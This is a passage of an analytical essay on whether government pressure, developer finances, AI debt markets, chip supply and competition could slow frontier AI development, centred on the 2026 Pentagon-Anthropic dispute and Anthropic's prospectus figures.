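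In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie finds that the laboratories strengthened the emphasis on fast arithmetic but had much less control over how designers achieved it. The leading supercomputers of the 1970s were fastest when they applied one operation to a long row of numbers. The laboratories bought them even though this design suited only some weapons calculations, and not those that relied on random sampling. Designers also had other customers to consider, such as weather forecasters and oil companies.

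### What did the Pentagon want from Anthropic?

In 2026 the US government used its position as a customer to pressure Anthropic, the frontier developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

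Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on lethal weapons and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another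 supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He also ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let someone sabotage military systems.

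The State Department, the Treasury, NASA and other agencies began cutting off access. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Yet the Pentagon evidently still wanted Claude. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

### Why did two courts reach opposite results?

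Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the directives and the designation on 26 March, but her injunction left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon was worried about security, it "could just stop using Claude".

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of Section 3252, the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

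Lin distinguished between the government's contractual power and its sovereign power. A government acts as a customer when it ends a contract, but it uses a power that no ordinary customer has when it forbids other companies to trade with a supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore did not restrict the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review that decision, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. ETV Bharat's *US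 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Both rulings can stand because the two laws are worded differently, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's public statements, while the majority in Washington attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

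The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have no access to a model after delivering it, but they thought its control over training was enough, because Anthropic could train Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. By that reasoning, the Pentagon could probably exclude any developer whose models refuse some requests, as nearly all commercial models do. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

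The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not apply to the rest of the federal government. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had already conceded in the California case that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was much broader.

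The panel's ruling could still change, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

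### How much did the exclusion cost Anthropic?

When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spent evenly, which is about 0.7% of that run rate.

The exclusion threatened more than that one agreement. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose half to all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to make the damage look large, since it was asking a judge to prevent it. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It called the danger to Anthropic "relatively contained", according to the Washington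 Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second, and rose another 47% to $16.96 billion in the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the second- and third-quarter figures. The first-quarter figure comes from subtracting the second quarter from the $16.3 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports for the first half. In November the company listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports.

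These figures show that Anthropic could grow without the Pentagon, but they don't show that the exclusion was harmless, because nobody knows what it would have earned otherwise. If it lost $3 billion of business in the first nine months of 2026, its revenue for the period was about 8% lower than it would have been, and a loss of that size is hard to see in a company growing this fast. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mostly to stronger competing models.

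The broadest measures were also in force for less than four weeks before Lin suspended them, so the later revenue figures are weak evidence of what a lasting ban on trade with military contractors would have done. Many large technology companies sell to the Pentagon, including the cloud providers whose computers Anthropic rents, so Anthropic could have lost its computing capacity as well as customers under such a ban.

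Some losses may also come later. Mondaq describes contractors rebuilding their software around other models and signing agreements with rival suppliers, and these customers may not switch back. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But if Anthropic was short of computing capacity, it could have sold other customers what the Pentagon no longer used, and its loss would be smaller than the value of the cancelled orders.

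### Can a buyer make developers slow down?

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic allowed too few uses of its models. It did not object to their capabilities or ask the company to develop them more slowly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael repeating the complaint on television on 20 November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two refused uses in the court record.

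The government remained interested in Anthropic's most capable models. In April, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic talked with senior White House officials about Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. According to The Week, the armed forces had also kept using the older Claude models in the war with Iran after the dispute began.

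When a customer changes suppliers, the money usually goes to a competitor. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Whatever their merits, the Pentagon still had a supplier of advanced AI.

A government that wanted slower development would have to offer a developer at least as much as it would lose by waiting. Suppose a developer releases one new model a year, which raises its revenue by 10%, and the government offers it a contract worth $100 million a year on condition that it delays each release for extra tests. If the developer has a run rate of $14 billion a year, each week of delay costs it about $27 million, so the contract would cover nearly four weeks. At Anthropic's third-quarter run rate of roughly $68 billion, a week costs about $130 million, more than the whole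 contract. The developer could also keep training the following model during the delay.

The example leaves out some of a government's influence as a customer. An official security approval can reassure banks and hospitals, and a government can tell its contractors which AI systems to use on its projects. Several governments that agreed on testing requirements would have more influence than one. Hegseth's ban was an extreme attempt to increase the Pentagon's influence by using other companies' dependence on military contracts.

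Even so, Anthropic kept its two restrictions. That is some evidence that purchasing pressure is weak against a developer with many other customers, but Anthropic considered the restrictions part of its purpose, and a developer with less conviction might have dropped them at once. The Pentagon also had more success with the rest of the industry, since Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

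The AI industry is closer to the chip industry of the late 1960s than to missile guidance, except that the government has provided a far smaller share of AI revenue from the start. The Pentagon can still redirect part of the work, for example by paying for models that run on classified networks or refuse fewer military requests.

### What stronger powers do governments have?

At the February meeting Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The law, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before the government called it a threat.

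The Act plainly lets the government go ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. It is much less clear whether the government can use the Act to force a company to supply a product on terms the company offers no customer. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

The Defense Production Act could slow AI development or speed it up. A developer uses the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers, so large priority orders from the military could delay its next training run, even if nobody intended that. But the Act also lets the government lend money for factories and buy equipment for them, which could ease a chip shortage.

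Governments have gone further in wartime. The United States stopped civilian car production from February 1942 until 1945 so that the factories could make tanks, aircraft engines and weapons. This shows that a government can halt a profitable industry within weeks, but this government had the support of a country at war, and it redirected the factories' work without reducing it.

A government can also restrict an AI developer through export controls, even if it buys nothing from the developer. In late June 2026, the US Commerce Department lifted restrictions on exporting two of Anthropic's models, according to *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, from the Greek news site Newsbeast. Such controls can cut a developer off from foreign customers even if its domestic business is thriving.

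### Would a state-run project make restraint easier?

A government could also take over frontier development or build its own models. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a project to build human-level AI, because private companies could not protect their secrets from China. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

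Both proposals aimed to keep the United States ahead, so they are arguments for faster development. Others have proposed a shared project to slow development. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) suggested a single international laboratory for the most advanced AI, with a ban on such work everywhere else. Staff there could stop to investigate a danger without worrying that a competitor would overtake them.

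A national project would end competition only among that country's own developers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American crash programme would alarm China and could provoke it to sabotage the project. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also worried that a national project would concentrate power. If one government controlled the only leading project, no rival company could refuse its demands or offer the public an alternative. The Pentagon dispute illustrates this worry, because officials running a state project could have approved the two uses that Anthropic refused.

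Cost is a practical obstacle to a government taking over AI developers. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic alone had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express. The payments run over many years and might shrink if the company failed, but a government that took over several developers would inherit obligations on this scale or have to renegotiate them.

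The Trump administration has so far preferred to work with private companies. Its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, combines government laboratories, scientific data and commercial AI to speed up research. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it does not replace the frontier developers.

If a government became the only funder of frontier AI in its country, it would have the kind of control that the US government had over missiles. A president could cancel a training run as Kennedy cancelled the B-70 bomber, and Congress could refuse to fund the next run. But officials who believed that a rival state was close behind would have little reason to use that power, and AI projects abroad would continue regardless.

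## Could AI run out of paying customers or capital?

Governments buy only a small share of what frontier developers sell, so private customers and investors have to pay for most of the next models. So far, investors have put up money ahead of revenue. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to thezvi, but had booked only about $21 billion of revenue since the start of 2025.

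### How does the money circulate?

A developer forecasts how much customers will pay for its future models. Investors buy its shares or lend it money based on that forecast, and the developer spends the money on chips and researchers. If the next model is better, customers pay more, and investors find the next forecast easier to believe.

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Customer demand far exceeded its plans, so its revenue rose much faster than its computing bill. For each dollar it spent on computing, it earned $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If growth fell short of its plans, buying this far ahead would leave Anthropic paying for computers its customers didn't need.

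Such plans can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026, but the company booked more than twice that in the first nine months of the year. If revenue had instead fallen short by the same factor, Anthropic would have had less than half the income it was counting on.

The loop can break if customers are satisfied with the models they have, investors stop believing the forecasts, or suppliers cannot deliver chips and electricity on time. A few large customers could also break it by cutting their spending. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

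Some of the money also goes from investors to AI companies and back. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it and sell access to Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through these two companies, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. When Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic uses the money to rent Google's computers, Google's cloud business grows without any new demand from outside. Sales of Claude do bring in outside money, because the businesses that use it pay for it themselves. But if those businesses lost interest, Amazon and Google would lose money on their shares, their computer rentals and their sales of Claude.

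### What do the developers earn and lose?

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, is the best evidence on the finances of a frontier developer. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, although figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. OpenAI has postponed its share listing, so the public knows its finances only through leaked accounts and press reports.

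| Developer | Period | Booked revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4.6 | More than 8 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | About 10 | 13.5 |

An operating loss is the amount by which a company's operating costs exceed its revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives Anthropic's loss for 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. It returned to a loss in the third quarter, when it took on an extra $5 billion of computing costs. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) gives the third-quarter losses for both Anthropic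 and OpenAI, citing the Financial Times.

Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 can mislead, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge rather than money the company spent. Investors had given Anthropic loans that they could exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required Anthropic to record a larger debt to them.

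Run rates mislead in the other direction. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. Its booked revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion. Both figures can be right, because the company was growing quickly. But the run rate assumes October's customers keep spending at the same level for a year, and many are free to leave.

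OpenAI is in a weaker position. Zitron (2026) made its 2025 accounts public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and put its total loss at about $38.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* draws on the same accounts but puts the total loss at $60.4 billion, so the operating loss of $20.9 billion is a safer guide to what the business cost to run. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cited unnamed people who expected the company to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

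OpenAI first sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had raised only about $15 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). It still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about two and a half years at the $40 billion a year it expects to use in 2027. That rate assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would use up $75 billion that year.

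### What would a developer cut first?

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The rest went to free access. Serving customers is already very profitable. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar customers paid after the cost of running the models, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

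The company therefore loses money because it is developing new models. Without its spending on computing for training, research and internal use, it would have made an operating profit of more than $5 billion instead of a loss of $0.7 billion. A developer short of money could keep serving its existing customers and make its largest saving by shrinking its next training run. Financial pressure would then affect the development of new models before the spread of existing ones, whereas a rule about releasing models would affect their spread first.

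Some investors might welcome slower development. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian market report, argues that it could make Anthropic more profitable, and Tech Trenches notes that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning a training delay made headlines. But a company whose models fell behind could soon lose the customers it needs to be profitable.

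Anthropic's contracts also limit how much it could save. Tom's Hardware adds up the computing deals named in the prospectus and gets $782–807 billion, less than the company's total commitments of about $895 billion at the end of September. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, whether or not it uses the computers. Its largest flexible deal, with SpaceXAI, is for about $3.1 billion a month, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice, but only after the first months of 2027.

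If customers bought less than Anthropic expected, it would still have to pay for its computers, and it could use them for research instead. The shortfall might even speed up development for a while, but only as long as the company could pay its bills.

Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything. Computing costs were 55% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). To keep computing costs at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $187 billion a year, more than twice its October run rate.

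Anthropic has time to find that revenue. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale and a related private sale raised another $107.3 billion in November. Together, these sums would pay for more than two years of the five deals even without any customers, if the company had no other costs.

### Who lends the money for data centres?

Until 2026, the four largest builders of data centres (Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) paid for them mostly out of profits from advertising, online shopping and software. UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely* cites an estimate by the investment firm Man Group that the four may spend more on capital projects in 2026 and 2027 than their businesses generate in cash.

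They have borrowed to cover the difference. AI-related companies issued more than $500 billion of debt between January and early December, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The large cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times as much as in all of 2025. Wells Fargo analysts estimate that bonds paid for about a third of AI capital spending in 2026, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* (2026). The article adds that this is a larger share than in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

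Lenders charge risky companies more than they charge the US government, and the difference in yield is called the spread. AI bonds have fallen in price since October, but by very different amounts. The table gives CNA's median figures for the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Increase in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
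| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |

Oracle owes far more than it generates in cash. CoreWeave, which rents out computers full of AI chips, had $35.6 billion in total debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave issued bonds that month at a yield of 9.675%. By early December, its unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular assets, yielded around 17.5%.

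Lenders had been more willing in the summer. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, that investors were lending $1.59 billion for a CoreWeave data centre at 7%, down from 10% the previous November. A few months of high yields are therefore weak evidence that lenders have turned away for good.

Higher interest also matters less for chips than for a nuclear plant, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. A company that borrows $1 for n years at an interest rate r and repays it in equal annual amounts must pay

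r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

each year. Over five years, that is about 24 cents at 7% and 32 cents at 17.5%. The higher rate raises the yearly cost by about 30%, since most of each payment goes on repaying the loan itself. An increase of that size would ruin a project with a thin profit margin. A developer with eager customers might simply pay more rent.

CoreWeave can also still borrow cheaply when a stronger company backs the loan. 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* reports that in early December CoreWeave sought $4.35 billion to buy chips for a contract with Meta, and investors offered more than $10 billion. Lenders are warier when CoreWeave itself is the customer. 赵's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* reports that investors demanded 9.25% to finance a site in Virginia that CoreWeave had agreed to rent in full, about 2.7 percentage points more than for other bonds with the same credit rating.

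So far, lenders have mainly changed which companies can build cheaply. Frontier developers use smaller cloud companies but could continue without them. Anthropic's agreements with two of them, Nscale and Lambda, come to about $86 billion, roughly a tenth of the computing deals in its prospectus. JPMorgan tentatively forecasts that AI-related companies with good credit ratings will borrow $450 billion in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on AI bonds.

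Even the best borrowers have had to pay more. A 30-year Meta bond issued in November paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, about 0.9 points more than a similar bond in April. Shares have become harder to sell too. Investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Yet in November, amid a political backlash after the US midterm elections, the company sold its shares for more than it had first proposed.

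### How long could spending keep growing by 77% a year?

After their first-quarter results, the four largest data-centre builders planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If that rate continued for n more years, they would spend

$725 billion × 1.77^n

This gives about $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is roughly an eighth of current annual US GDP and about two and a half times the four companies' combined revenue in 2025.

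The income from AI is much smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI together booked about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace. If the equipment and buildings last six years on average, the four companies' purchases from 2026 to 2029 would lose about $1.4 trillion in value each year. Customers would have to pay at least that much, plus electricity and staff, before investors earned anything. Some of this equipment serves advertising and ordinary cloud computing, so AI would not have to cover it all. Even so, AI revenue would have to grow about tenfold in three years to come close.

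Growth of 77% a year will therefore almost certainly end before 2029, and forecasters already expect it to slow. Mint reports planned spending of about $730 billion for 2026 and somewhat over $1 trillion for 2027, an increase of around 40%.

Slower growth in spending would not by itself cap AI capability. Even if the four companies never spent more than $730 billion a year, chips improving at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimated would let the same budget buy about 3.4 times as much computation after three years.

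How much this would slow AI depends on what extra computation achieves. In an older analysis, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied models that write computer programs. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. The same trend implied 80% for a $1 billion model and only 90% for a $1 trillion one. If a company relied on scale alone, each improvement would soon cost more than customers would pay for it.

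CSET also noted that the best results already exceeded those projections because people had found better ways to use existing models. Researchers with a fixed budget can therefore keep making progress, although they need computers to test their ideas. Funding would cap progress only if using more computing power and finding better methods both became too expensive for every developer that could still raise money.

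### Are customers close to having enough?

According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), the biggest open question about Anthropic is why its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. If demand for its coding tools is nearly saturated, the company could struggle to pay for the computing it has ordered.

Another possible explanation is stronger competing models, which thezvi blames. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more than its computers could supply. If so, its revenue understated demand. But the company was selling shares when it said this, and its growth slowed in a quarter when it was paying for much more computing. Its October figures are more encouraging. The run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in a month, and three months at that pace would bring growth of about 48%, compared with 47% in the third quarter.

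By September 2026, existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left, according to The Indian Express. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 a year, up from around 950. They already include more than half of the 500 largest American companies, so future growth will depend increasingly on smaller or foreign companies, or on large ones using Claude for more work.

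Each price cut makes saturation more dangerous for a developer. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, reduced the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to order 1.67 times as many tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same. When the price of a fixed capability falls to a quarter in a year, the amount of work has to quadruple. Demand has grown this fast so far because cheaper models made new uses worthwhile. That growth will stop first in jobs of limited size, such as checking invoices, because a company has only so many to check, however little each check costs.

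Many companies have yet to adopt AI seriously, which leaves room for growth. In late 2023, fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. By the end of 2025 about 18% said they did, although part of the rise came from the bureau broadening its question. In a 2025 survey of larger organisations by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten used AI somewhere, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5% of their profit to AI.

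Customers can keep buying a tool for some time before it raises their profits, especially while they are still learning to use it. But they may also mistake activity for results. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied about 10,000 software developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more sets of changes into their code, but reviewing each set took 91% longer, and Faros found no clear company-wide improvement. In a trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

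Other work shows real gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as they gained access to an AI assistant, and the problems they solved per hour rose by 15%. Problems solved are better evidence of output than a count of code changes, because they are something the employer wanted. All three studies used weaker systems than customers were buying in 2026, so the coding results in particular may be out of date.

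The difference between activity and output matters for revenue because most of Anthropic's customers pay by use. Metered use brought in about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Business Standard. A coding assistant that makes five attempts at a problem can earn more than one that succeeds on the first try. If customers begin to judge AI by finished products or higher profits, some may find that they can spend less.

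Slow diffusion could then slow development by leaving developers less money to spend. If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, many customers will need years to reorganise their work before they are willing to pay much more. Suppose Anthropic's revenue in 2027 were $100 billion instead of $150 billion, and it still kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. It would have $33 billion less for everything else. In the first half of 2026, it was spending about $12 billion a year on computing for training, research and internal use, so a $33 billion shortfall could force it to postpone or shrink its next models.

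Patient shareholders could cover the gap between AI companies' spending and their revenue, but lenders must be repaid on fixed dates. The more these companies rely on debt, the less time they have for revenue from customers to catch up with spending.

### What can money not buy quickly?

A developer with plenty of cash may still have to wait for chips, memory and electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes several years to build and equip. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory these chips need. New power lines, transformers and gas turbines can take just as long as a chip factory, and builders may also have to wait for permits.

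When demand grows faster than suppliers can increase production, prices rise first. If spending on equipment rose by 77% and prices rose by 30%, buyers would get only 36% more equipment (1.77 / 1.3 = 1.36). High prices then lead suppliers to build more factories, and the shortage eases a few years later. Tom's Hardware links OpenAI's growing cash burn partly to steeply rising hardware costs.

Delays also worry lenders, because a data centre earns nothing until it opens. The rating agency S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds in November after late power lines delayed the opening of its Chicago site to 2028. *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026), another German article on AI debt, reports that Oracle postponed payments at a delayed site in New Mexico by invoking a contract clause for events beyond its control.

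As long as supply limits AI more than investment does, a modest fall in investment would do little to slow it. Developers would stop outbidding one another for chips, so prices would drop and factories would sell about as many chips for less money. Suppliers would bear most of the loss at first and would build fewer factories only later.

Chip supply may have begun to overtake demand. In early December, The Information reported unsold servers with Nvidia chips and falling rental prices. If that continues, the growth of computing will depend more on money and customers than on chip factories. Even then, a shortage of electricity could keep spare servers from being used.

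### What would a financial crash stop?

The closest precedent is the dot-com crash. In the late 1990s, investors paid high prices for internet companies with little revenue, and telecommunications firms borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq share index fell by 78%. Hundreds of internet companies closed, and the telecommunications giant WorldCom went bankrupt. American telecommunications companies cut their capital spending by about half.

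The crash stopped the building of new networks for several years, but use of the internet kept growing. Traffic roughly doubled each year, and the number of users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but its sales kept rising. The telecommunications firms had laid far more fibre than anyone needed, so the price of sending data collapsed, and later companies could offer video and other services cheaply.

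An AI crash would probably begin with weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave, whose lenders already demand high yields. Companies would cancel data centres they had not started building, and developers that spend more than they earn would have to merge, find a richer owner or stop training frontier models. Orders already under way would still add computing capacity for a year or two, so the slowdown in training would come later than the fall in share prices. It might last several years.

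If AI companies went bankrupt, their trained models and chips would still exist, and new owners could buy the chips at a discount and use them for research. If the four largest builders halved their capital spending, as the telecommunications companies did, they would still spend about $365 billion a year. That is not far below the $410 billion they spent in 2025, when AI was improving rapidly.

Fibre laid in 1999, during the dot-com boom, can still carry data today, whereas chips left over from an AI boom may be worn out or uncompetitive after about six years. Buildings and power connections would last much longer, making a recovery cheaper. But if investors stayed away for a decade, developers would have to train new models on a shrinking stock of ageing chips.

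A crash would also affect some developers more than others. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, and its bonds have barely fallen in the sell-off. OpenAI will need new money from investors within a few years unless its revenue grows as quickly as it hopes. A crash could therefore leave frontier development to a few companies with other sources of income, and to governments that wanted to continue.

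## Does competition stop developers and states from slowing down?

Two leading developers delayed training in 2026 despite competition. Even a developer with plenty of money can decide to wait, for example to protect its models from thieves before training a more capable one. Many people doubt that any developer would wait for long, because rivals would take its customers and its lead. States also worry about rivals overtaking them, and they fear losing wars.

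### How does rivalry select technologies?

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a general version of this argument, which he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that any group can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. Opponents of technological determinism used to say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

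Competition can produce an outcome even if nobody wants it. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. But farming societies could feed more people on the same land, and so raise larger armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes the conclusion of MacInnes and colleagues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

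Dafoe thinks technological determinism and the social shaping of technology can both be right, at different scales. A sociologist who follows one firm for ten years sees people argue over designs and choose between them, while someone who compares societies over many centuries sees mostly the choices that survived.

Competition must be strong to weed out those who forgo a technology. Japan's rulers banned most large ships in 1635 and kept the ban for more than two centuries, while few foreign powers threatened them. They lifted it in 1853, the year American warships arrived to demand trade. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, argues that such cases should lead people to expect more possible paths for technology than they usually do.

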